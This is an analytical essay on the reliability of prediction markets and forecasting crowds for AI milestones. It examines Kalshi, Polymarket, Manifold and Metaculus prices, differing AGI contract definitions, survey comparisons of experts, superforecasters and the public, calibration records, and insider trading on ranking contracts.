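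These figures are a poor basis for correcting the price of an AI contract. Le's longest period combines contracts with five weeks left and contracts with years left, and he excluded trades below 5 cents and above 95. He estimates that roughly half of the variation among his detailed slopes is statistical noise, and he could not predict the slopes for one subject well from those for the others.

Weather markets allow a cleaner test because they settle every day. The Polymarket weather study followed 2,189 markets on daily high temperatures in ten cities between December 2025 and July 2026, from 48 hours before the day's peak to one hour before it. Two days' interest on a dollar is about a fiftieth of a cent, so any larger change in bias over those two days must have another cause.

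Longshots were overpriced by about 0.9 percentage points 48 hours before the peak, and the error faded as the peak approached. Six hours before the peak, however, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents had become overpriced by about 10 percentage points, the opposite of the usual favourite–longshot bias. Forecasts of the whole range of temperatures still improved towards the peak. In *Makers and Takers*, an earlier version of their Kalshi study, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) also found that prices became more accurate as markets approached closing.

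The weather study is a small preprint, and the result of its trading-rule test is very uncertain even with daily data. Betting against the expensive contracts in July returned 50.7% after fees, but on only 184 trades, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 103%.

### Several meanings of AGI

A trader who is willing to wait must also decide what the contract will pay on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), argues that "reaching AGI" is not a question anyone can settle cleanly, so each platform must substitute something narrower. The substitutes differ a good deal:

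| Question | What counts as Yes |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI |
| Kalshi, any company | Any company officially claims AGI outright |
| Manifold, yearly deadlines | An AI could in theory perform any intellectual task that a human can |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a set of tests of knowledge, programming and robotics |

A company could announce AGI for publicity without having a system that meets Manifold's description, or build such a system and avoid the term for legal or commercial reasons. A machine that could do every office job but couldn't handle physical objects might meet Manifold's description but not Metaculus's.

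In early 2025, Kalshi's traders gave OpenAI a 24% chance of announcing AGI that year, and Polymarket's gave it 27%. Manifold's traders gave only a 14% chance that any developer would achieve AGI. If all these prices were right, at least 10 of Kalshi's 24 percentage points represented an announcement without AGI, even assuming that any AGI would come from OpenAI and be announced. Alternatively, Kalshi's and Manifold's traders disagreed. Lost interest is too small to explain the gap, because at 4% a year it could keep the price of a 14% event only as high as about 17 cents.

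The same comparison works for Kalshi's current contracts. Solflare's listings show a 64% chance that some company will claim AGI before 2029. The chance that OpenAI will do so before 2029 must lie between the 26% listed for 2028 and the 44% listed for 2030. If the prices date from the same time and are consistent, they imply at least a 20% chance that another company, but not OpenAI, will make the claim before 2029. Journalists who quoted 26%, 44% and 64% as "the chance of AGI" would be describing three different events.

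Another weakness of an announcement contract is that some traders may be able to influence the outcome. An employee with a say in how OpenAI describes a new model, for example, could profit from choosing the words "artificial general intelligence". Page and Clemen mention work by Ottaviani and Sørensen on markets of this kind. The price may still be a good forecast, but the market itself has changed the probability of the outcome. This is unlikely to matter much when the sums at stake are small, but the risk would grow with the market.

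Rules based on tests are harder to influence but can become outdated. The Metaculus question requires an average of at least 90% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and at least 90% on APPS, a set of programming problems, with one attempt at each. By early 2025, developers had not reported results on both tests for most of the best models. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often become much less informative within two years of release because AI systems reach the top scores. A system might therefore meet the requirements long before anyone runs the tests to prove it.

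Sarma and colleagues think that narrow definitions probably make market forecasts too early, because a narrow target is easier to reach than AGI in the broad sense. This is plausible when the target is an announcement, which requires no capability. It is less convincing for the Metaculus question, whose robotics requirement makes it harder to meet than many definitions of AGI.

Doubt about a ruling affects the price in the same way as doubt about the event. Polymarket's FrontierMath contract, for example, doesn't name a tier. Suppose a trader is 95% sure that OpenAI's claimed score on Tier 4 is genuine and 60% sure that a result on that tier is enough to settle the contract at Yes. If nothing else could settle it at Yes, the contract is worth 57 cents to her (0.95 × 0.60). Someone who read that price as a forecast of mathematical ability would think she seriously doubted the model, when most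 of her doubt is about the rule.

### When the forecast date moves

Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so having money tied up for years doesn't distort their forecasts. Their dates for AGI have still moved a long way. Sarma and colleagues report that the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They describe this as a move towards earlier dates, which is true of the whole period, but the median has recently moved later, from around the middle of 2030 in early 2025 to October 2032 by July 2026.

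Metaculus also has an easier question, on "weakly general AI". In the eleven months from August 2025 to July 2026, its median forecast moved sixteen months later, from April 2027 to August 2028.

Much of that change could have come from the passage of time alone. Suppose forecasters in August 2025 thought the milestone was equally likely to happen in each coming month, as long as it hadn't happened yet. Their median was 20 months away. If by July 2026 they had learned only that it still hadn't happened, the median would again have been 20 months away, in March 2028. Only the remaining five months of the change would require a less optimistic view of AI, a new reading of the rules or a different set of forecasters.

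On the same assumption, the August 2025 forecast implied a 68% chance that nothing would qualify by July 2026, so the lack of a qualifying system by then is very weak evidence against the forecast. The implied chance of success before April 2027 would have fallen from 50% to about 22%, but even a good 50% forecast has to move to 0% or 100% eventually.

A steady trend would be more worrying, because if forecasters use their information well, nobody should be able to predict whether they will next raise or lower their estimate of the chance of success by a fixed deadline. The move from 2070 to 2030 might mean that they were too slow to react to progress in AI, or that progress kept surprising them in the same direction. We can't tell which from one question, because all the revisions concern a single outcome.

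The outcome in April 2027 won't show whether the August 2025 median was a good forecast. That median implied a 50% chance that an AI would qualify by then, so its squared error for that deadline will be 0.25 whether or not one does. The probabilities that forecasters gave to much earlier and much later deadlines would be a better test, as would their record on other AI questions that have already resolved.

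## What people who know little about AI expect of it

If traders who know little about AI tend to be wrong in the same direction, they will distort market prices on AI milestones. In surveys, the typical member of the American public expects slower progress than AI experts do on most questions. None of these surveys involved betting, however, and people who choose to bet on AI may have quite different expectations.

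### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. About once a month, it sends five or six questions about AI to the same three groups of people. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report the results of the first three surveys:

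| Group | People | Pay per survey | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| Public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

The experts are 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. Most earned the title by finishing a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament in the top 2%. The members of the public had mostly taken part in the institute's earlier studies. Murphy and colleagues weighted the public's answers to match the American population on traits such as age, income, education and party.

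Each question comes with background information, recent figures where they exist, and resolution rules. When the answer is a number, participants usually give three values, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Accurate forecasters can win prizes on top of their pay. A member of LEAP's public sample is therefore probably better informed, at least while answering, than someone who bets after seeing a headline.

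Murphy and colleagues compared the public with experts on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster or slower progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%, with no significant difference in the rest. The forecasts come from only 14 questions, asked for different years and probabilities, so they are not 68 separate tests. The typical gap was modest. If one expert and one member of the public were picked at random, the expert would have the faster forecast about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

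The gap was large for FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which Polymarket has a contract. LEAP asked for the best score on its three easier tiers, when the record was 19%:

| Best score by the end of | Median expert | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% |

The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, so both groups were too low and the public was further off. The outcome was just inside the range that the median expert considered likely (23.3% to 41.3%) and well outside the public's (20% to 35%). LEAP's scoring rule multiplies the size of each miss by the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome falling on the other side of the forecast. The median answers receive an average penalty of 3.1 points for the experts and 5.4 for the public. This is only one question, and Murphy and colleagues plan a proper comparison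 of accuracy as more questions resolve.

Both groups' forecasts for later years already look too low, given that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a score of 98% on the harder Tier 4. The comparison isn't exact, because LEAP's rules call for a test on the problems as they stood in April 2025, and Epoch AI has since revised them.

### Where the public does not expect less

Most contracts are about whether something will happen, rather than a number such as a benchmark score. The LEAP question most like a capability contract was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Uninformed traders who thought like LEAP's public would have little reason to push the price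 of a contract on this question away from the experts' forecast.

On a few questions, the public expected more of AI than experts did. In late 2025, LEAP asked when three companies with at most five full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives medians of 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters. The public also expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2027, compared with 1.6% for experts, but for 2040 the public expected 15% and experts 25%.

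The drug forecasts look a little like the misjudgement of small and large chances that may cause the favourite–longshot bias, though they concern shares of sales rather than probabilities, and the Millennium Prize answers don't show the same pattern. The public doesn't always overrate dramatic events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median member of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%.

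Another apparent exception depends on how one reads the survey question. LEAP asked what share of its panellists would choose a "rapid" scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at most things by 2030, as the best description of that year. Murphy and colleagues report the answers as the chance of that scenario, 26% among the public and 23% among experts. But someone certain that progress would be slow might still expect a fifth of the panel to disagree. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a related complaint about a later LEAP survey, arguing that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did.

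### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest on record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

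| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year by which an 8-hour horizon has a 50% chance | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two groups' medians.

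The public and the experts nearly agreed about 2026, but their dates for the eight-hour milestone were nine years apart. Getting from 3 hours 6 minutes to 8 hours takes less than one and a half doublings. If progress were steady, the public's date would imply one doubling about every eight years, and the experts' date one about every three years. Yet the public's forecast for 2026 implied a doubling in about eight months. Perhaps the recent figures that LEAP supplies keep near-term guesses close together, while guesses about later years depend more on people's general impression of AI. Some participants may also have thought that progress would stop, which would push back their dates without implying slow, steady growth.

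The public's general impression also seems slow to change. LEAP asked in 2025 and again in spring 2026 how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. If uninformed traders are equally slow to react, the prices they influence will lag behind both good and bad results.

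The median expert would value a contract on the eight-hour milestone by the end of 2030 at about 50 cents, and the median member of the public would value it at less. If the experts are right and people with the public's views supply much of the money, the price will be too low. But the experts could be wrong, and they have underestimated AI before. In late 2025 the median expert forecast a top score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey closed. A reader commented that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so the score depends on very few problems.

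### Whether ignorance lowers the forecast

Comparing the public's forecasts with experts' can't show that ignorance by itself makes people expect less of AI, because the two groups differ in more than knowledge. People who believe that AI is advancing quickly may be more likely to work on it, which would raise the experts' forecasts even if their knowledge did not.

Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they were chosen for accuracy, not for their work on AI. They agreed with the experts on FrontierMath, but on some other questions they were even more cautious than the public. The median expert predicted that driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 12% and the median superforecaster 8%. A low forecast is therefore not a reliable sign that someone knows little.

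Murphy and colleagues also compared members of the public whose forecasting accuracy they knew from other studies. The less accurate people tended to predict slightly faster progress on the Millennium Prize, driverless cars and drug discovery, and slightly faster growth in electricity use, but slightly slower growth in AI investment and AI companionship. The correlations were weak, at most 0.27 in either direction, which would explain about 7% of the variation in people's rankings. Still, on the question most like a capability contract, the poorer forecasters leaned towards AI succeeding. The accuracy scores measure forecasting skill rather than knowledge of AI, but poor forecasters' bets can distort prices too.

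### Enthusiasts who were about right on benchmarks

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest invited readers of its newsletter and followers on X to forecast the coming year. The 421 volunteers expected AI to advance much faster than LEAP's public did. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less.

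Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
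| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. People who forecast after the announcement had more information.

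The volunteers expected fast progress, but they didn't consistently overestimate it. Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. They badly underestimated revenue, partly because the starting figure for OpenAI was several months old. Epoch AI calculated that with up-to-date figures, even their more optimistic growth rate, a tripling each year, would have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, perhaps because people who worry about AI expect others to start worrying too.

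The excellent FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median forecast from people who answered before o3 was about 30% below the final score, and the median from those who answered after it was about 10% too high. These errors partly cancelled, which gave a combined median of 40%.

The volunteers did worse on the questions most like contracts, which were about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models by the end of the year. Their median forecasts were a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three ratings from one company are too few to judge the volunteers' skill, but they show that people who forecast benchmark scores well may not do as well on yes-or-no events.

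Volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual accuracy scores ran from about −6 to 2. The first group averaged −0.014 and the second 0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that the world is "naively" on track for human-level AI by 2030, since the volunteers were about right on benchmarks and 2030 was their median date for it. But because volunteers with later dates did about as well, a trader's good record on this year's benchmarks is weak evidence that the trader is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

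### Who chooses to bet

The volunteers may resemble the traders on some AI markets more closely than LEAP's public does. The survey's FrontierMath question also appeared on Metaculus and Manifold, both times under the title *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* The Metaculus version, which the site credits to the survey's community, had 22 forecasters and a last estimate of 42.4%. The Manifold version had 113 traders, who at one point gave a 57% chance to a score below 35% and only 9% to the range from 40% to 45%, where the result fell.

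The 14 traders in a smaller Manifold market on the same question leaned the other way, putting the chance of a score of 50% or more at 59%. The prices may come from different times of the year, so the two groups didn't necessarily disagree. Either way, the forecasts of traders interested enough in AI to bet on a specialist benchmark could be too low as well as too high.

One Manifold user, a doctoral student in mathematics, described himself as a significant AI sceptic compared with most of the site's users, but probably not compared with the general population. This is only one person's impression, but it fits the idea that Manifold attracts AI enthusiasts. Kalshi and Polymarket, where sport brings in much of the money, may attract a different crowd. Polymarket's trading records don't show whether an account's owner knows anything about AI.

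Traders can lean towards Yes even if the population they come from leans towards No, because the people who favour Yes may be keener to bet. Suppose a contract on the eight-hour milestone costs 50 cents, and of 1,000 people, 700 think that is too much and 300 think it is too little. If 1% of the doubters and 5% of the believers bet, seven people buy No and 15 buy Yes.

Such a reversal is plausible, because traders overestimate the chance of Yes on Kalshi's contracts about people and companies, and tying up money in a No bet for years is costly. But the Kalshi evidence includes contracts that aren't about capabilities.

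The LEAP results suggest that a market of ordinary Americans, each betting the same sum on their stated beliefs, would often price benchmark milestones below the experts' forecasts. That doesn't mean prices on Kalshi or Polymarket are too low, because we don't know whether the people trading AI contracts there share the public's views. The AI Digest results don't settle this either, since those volunteers had no money at stake and many worked in AI. A better test would be to ask people who trade AI contracts what they know about AI, then compare the direction and returns of their bets. Without that evidence, the public's low expectations are not a good reason to adjust an AI price upwards.

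## The record of markets and forecasting crowds on AI questions

Comparing past forecasts with what happened is a more direct way to judge market prices on AI questions. The most detailed record comes from Metaculus's forecasting crowd. Few scored records exist for AI prediction markets themselves, and the fullest covers Manifold, where markets mostly use play money.

### Metaculus and the "near chance" dispute

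In 2023 Metaculus scored its forecasts on 152 resolved AI questions (lower is better):

| Questions | Median forecast | Weighted forecast | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no (Brier score) | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 numerical (CRPS) | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The weighted forecast is the site's second aggregate, which gives more weight to people with good records. The baseline assigns 50% to every yes-or-no question and spreads probability evenly over the allowed range on every numerical one. The questions covered funding, legislation, hardware and the number of research papers as well as capabilities, so the record is not limited to capability milestones.

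A critic called Metaculus's AI forecasts close to random. In the site's "artificial intelligence" category, the median forecast had a Brier score of 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%, compared with 0.126 across all subjects. Metaculus replied that this category contained only a small part of its AI questions. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, two of its staff, added that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a score worse than 0.207 on any question with a true probability between 30% and 70%. When they simulated outcomes assuming the median forecasts were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

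This is a good defence of the crowd's calibration but a weaker answer to the critic, since forecasters can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. The 50% baseline is also easy to beat when most questions resolve No. If fewer than 29% resolve Yes, a forecaster who predicts that share every time scores better than 0.207. The share was 27% in an earlier set of 41 Metaculus AI questions. If it was similar here, the median forecast may have added nothing, though the weighted one would still have come out slightly ahead. That share is a demanding baseline, because nobody knows it in advance.

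The critic's figures also suggest that the median was least useful early on, when people most needed it. Six months before resolution, the median scored 0.240 in the disputed category and the weighted forecast scored 0.119. The gap suggests that some forecasters on the site knew much more than the median reflected, though its size is very uncertain because only 21 questions had been open that long.

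### Errors of direction and errors of confidence

The forecaster Charles Dillon tested in 2021 whether the Metaculus crowd overestimated AI progress. He took each forecast a quarter of the way through the question's life, before late news could make the answer obvious. On the 41 questions just mentioned, which asked whether some development would happen by a certain date, the forecasts implied about 17 successes, but there were 11. If the outcomes were independent, so few successes would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. But one slow period in AI research could have delayed many of the developments, and Dillon considered the evidence weak.

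He found no such bias on 16 numerical questions, where progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on the other eight. But the forecasters were far too confident, since only two of the 16 answers fell within the middle half of the forecast range, when about eight should have.

This overconfidence helps explain why the weighted forecast did worse than the median on numerical questions. A Metaculus researcher wrote that the median was already overconfident on the worst-performing numerical AI questions, and that the weighted forecast made this worse by pushing it further towards the extremes. Suppose a forecast for a benchmark score spreads its probability evenly between 40% and 60%, and an adjustment narrows the range to 45–55%. If the score turns out to be 50%, the adjustment improves the CRPS from 0.017 to 0.008, but if it turns out to be 65%, the CRPS worsens from 0.117 to 0.133.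 The adjustment therefore helps only if the original range was too wide.

The best test of whether forecasts run too high or too low comes from a later tournament. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus, with cash prizes, and 69 of them had resolved by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each answer fell in the weighted forecast when the question closed. The forecasts were neither too high nor too low overall, but only because errors in different subjects cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both progress in computing hardware and the number of research papers.

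The benchmark result is the one that matters for capability milestones, because traders who made the same mistake would price contracts on reaching a given score too low. Dillon's questions gave weak evidence of the opposite mistake, but most were short (half stayed open for 77 days or less), and a development can miss a short deadline simply because nobody submits a result in time. Prieto also doubted that the hardware and publication questions had much to do with AI progress. One hardware measure was a ranking of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines.

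The tournament forecasts were not very accurate. About 70% of them beat an even spread of probability, and their average score was 0.70 on a logarithmic scale where an even spread scores 0 and higher is better. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. Accuracy did not improve with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100, or decline with the time between a question's closing and its resolution. When forecasts were too optimistic, they tended to be wrong by a lot. The answer fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th, whereas with good calibration it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

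*How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* (Hobbhahn, 2022) reported a more favourable result, finding decent accuracy and calibration on 22 Metaculus questions. These fell into the same four groups as the tournament's questions (benchmarks, hardware, papers and economics), so the two analyses probably overlap and are not independent evidence.

All these results are now dated. Most of the tournament's questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared or very soon afterwards, and today's AI forecasters have seen several years of rapid progress since then.

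### Scored markets on Manifold

Converting the skill scores in *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* back into approximate Brier scores gives a fuller picture of the site's AI markets:

| Manifold tag | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill after 3 days | Brier after 3 days | Brier at midpoint | Brier 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
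| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Large language models | 316 | 34% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A market can carry several tags, so the rows overlap. Markets tagged AI safety have the best Brier scores in the table but are tied for the lowest early skill. Three-quarters of them resolved NO, which made good Brier scores easier to get.

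The tag closest to capability milestones is probably "Technical AI timelines". Halfway through their lives, markets with this tag had a Brier score of 0.16, about 30% better than always forecasting 37%. Their prices were informative but left most of the uncertainty unresolved. Across all subjects, the prices of markets that took about a year to resolve had essentially no predictive skill three days after the markets opened.

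Manifold's 0.15 on AI and the 0.207 of Metaculus's median can't be used to rank the two sites, because the questions, years and moments of scoring all differ. The Manifold figures also come from the post's flawed selection of markets, so they are only a rough indication of how AI markets have done.

### Settled contracts for real money

The large studies of Kalshi and Polymarket do not score AI contracts separately, and individual settled contracts are a poor substitute. Early prices on whether OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025 were 24 cents on Kalshi and 27 cents on Polymarket. OpenAI did not announce it, so those prices had squared errors of 0.06 and 0.07. These are good scores, but a forecast of 2% would have scored better, and the same prices would have scored poorly if OpenAI had made the announcement. The two contracts also amount to one observation because they depended on the same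 event.

To judge whether such prices are biased, a researcher needs many contracts at similar prices. Suppose contracts that trade at 5 cents win only 4% of the time. The standard error of an observed share of winners is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the probability and n is the number of independent contracts. For a one-point error to equal two standard errors, n must be 4 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.01² = 1,900. The same formula gives the numbers for other prices and larger errors:

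| Price | 1-point error | 2-point error | 5-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 1,900 | 475 | 76 |
| 20 cents | 6,400 | 1,600 | 256 |
| 50 cents | 10,000 | 2,500 | 400 |

Even these numbers are low. With 1,900 contracts, a researcher would still miss a true one-point error about half the time because of random variation. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,800 contracts.

AI contracts are also rarely independent of each other. For example, Polymarket lists one contract on whether any model will reach a coding score of 1560 on Arena by the end of 2026, and another on whether any will reach 1600. A model that reached 1600 would settle both at Yes. If contracts came in groups of ten and the outcomes within each group had a correlation of 0.2, the researcher would need 2.8 times as many contracts, or about 5,300 instead of 1,900.

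An average error across all prices is easier to measure. With 4,215 independent markets and a Brier score of 0.15, the standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points. But the average could hide a favourite–longshot bias, because the errors on low-priced and high-priced contracts would cancel. Le argues that a price is more informative when readers know how past prices behaved for the same subject, time to settlement and level of trading. Sorting AI contracts by all three would leave very few in each group.

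Sarma and colleagues propose frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can measure calibration on AGI directly. Even if every forecast were 5%, a series with 50 independent questions each quarter would take nine and a half years to supply the 1,900 needed to measure a small bias. It could detect a five-point error in those forecasts within five months. Such tournaments are therefore better suited to catching large errors and identifying good forecasters than to measuring small biases in low-priced contracts.

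### Contracts on which company leads

Ranking contracts settle more often than most AI contracts and attract far more money. In June 2026, Polymarket's contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of the month had drawn $1.86 million in trading volume, according to Struct. The contract on whether any AI model would reach a Coding Arena score of 1560 had drawn $1,151 from 29 traders (Struct, *Will any AI model reach 1560 Coding Arena Score*).

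Markets on monthly rankings could eventually supply a long record, but many of their prices are easy to get right. About four days before the April 2026 ranking closed, Anthropic's contract was priced at 91 cents and OpenAI's at 9, according to Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1600 Coding Arena Score*. Anyone could look up the current leader, so the main uncertainty was whether a rival would overtake it in the remaining days. The contracts on DeepSeek and Baidu had together handled about $223,000 in trades, yet both were priced at 0 cents, so heavy trading in a contract doesn't show that its outcome was ever in much doubt.

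A contract with months to run is a harder test, because traders have to predict which models will come out as well as how good they will be. Kalshi has contracts on which company will lead the "Coding Average" ranking on the LiveBench benchmark at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. LiveBench's operators regularly rewrite its questions so that models can't succeed by memorising answers. Sun Media's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that in late August Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points, about two points ahead of OpenAI's best model, and that Anthropic's contract cost nearly 60 cents.

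The article contrasts this price with a lower estimate from a panel of eight unnamed members. It calls them experts but also calls the group an "AI panel", so they could be AI researchers or language models. The gap is therefore not evidence that traders disagreed with experts.

Kalshi lists nine companies, and if any other company leads, the Yes contracts on all nine pay nothing. A set of one Yes contract on each company is therefore worth less than $1. If the chance of an unlisted winner is 10%, the set is worth 90 cents.

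Such a winner is possible. In August Abacus.AI, which had no contract on Kalshi, was in fifth place, only 3.5 points behind the leader. It had built its model by further training Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had ever led the ranking.

Traders seem to have left little room for a surprise. In June, Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* showed Anthropic at 62%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 6%. These add up to 99%, leaving about one point for every other company, listed or not. Suppose the true chance that some other company would win was 10%. A trader who noticed could buy No on all three leaders:

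1. At the displayed prices, the No contracts cost 38 + 69 + 94 cents, or $2.01.
2. If one of the three companies leads, two of the contracts pay and she receives $2, a loss of 1 cent.
3. If any other company leads, all three pay and she receives $3, a gain of 99 cents.
4. Her average profit is 9 cents before fees. Kalshi's usual taker fee would take about 3.5 cents of that.

This leaves about 5.5 cents on $2.05, or 2.7% over six months. Paying two cents more than the displayed price for each contract would eliminate her profit. Traders could therefore overlook a 10% chance without giving anyone much incentive to correct them. The leaders' prices would then be too high as forecasts. If Anthropic's chances relative to OpenAI and Google were priced correctly, its 62-cent contract would be worth about 56 cents.

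Comparison sites can mislead readers by averaging contracts that pay on different events. Prediction Hunt's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* pairs the Kalshi contract with one on Polymarket and gives Anthropic an average of 37.8%. But Polymarket's contract pays on the first company to reach 1550 on Arena's text leaderboard. One company could reach 1550 first and another could lead LiveBench in December, so the average is not the probability of any event.

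### When someone already knows the answer

Some people know about a model's release or test scores weeks before the public. Their bets can make prices in markets on model rankings more accurate, at other traders' expense. Suppose everyone outside a company gives it a 60% chance of leading a ranking. One in ten of the traders who accept offers works at the company, knows the answer and buys the winning side. The others have no inside information and are equally likely to buy Yes or No.

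If the company is going to lead, 55% of the orders will be for Yes (the insiders' 10% plus half of the other 90%), compared with 45% if it isn't. A market maker who starts with an estimate of 60% should therefore raise it to about 65% after an order for Yes and lower it to about 55% after an order for No. To avoid losing money, she has to sell Yes at 65 cents and buy it at 55.

An ordinary trader who buys Yes at 65 cents gets a contract worth 60 cents to him on average. The market maker breaks even, so the trader's loss of about 5 cents goes to the insider. Insiders' orders also make the price more accurate. If the company is going to lead, Yes orders will outnumber No orders by about ten in every hundred. An excess of ten would raise the price from 60 cents to about 92 and reduce its squared error from 0.16 to less than 0.01. Anyone who quoted the price before those orders arrived would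 not have benefited from the insiders' knowledge.

An insider seldom knows the whole answer to a ranking question. An employee of one company may know that its next model scores 87 on coding but not that a rival is about to release one that scores 88. She also can't know in August how well a model will do if her company won't finish training it until November.

OpenAI has confirmed one case of insider trading by an employee. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a WIRED report that the company fired someone who had used its confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI didn't disclose the trades, so they may not have concerned a model release. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* reports that 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser.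 The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show who owned the accounts or what the owners knew, and a browser launch is not a capability milestone.

In another case, described in much more detail, American prosecutors allege that a Google engineer looked up unpublished data on the year's most popular searches and made more than $1.2 million by betting on which celebrities would appear in the company's annual list, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026). Associated Press' *Google employee charged with using confidential search data* (2026) adds that he allegedly first bet on Kendrick Lamar to top the list, then placed new bets when later internal data showed the singer D4vd ahead. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. The contracts were not about AI, but like those on Arena and LiveBench,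 they paid according to a ranking that some people could anticipate before its publication.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket and Kalshi courted people with inside information because their bets add a "signal" to the price. But the rules of Kalshi's LiveBench contract, as reproduced by Solflare, bar employees of the organisation that supplies the result, and anyone who holds material non-public information, from trading. Polymarket also says it prohibits insider trading, and recently rewrote its rules to make this clearer.

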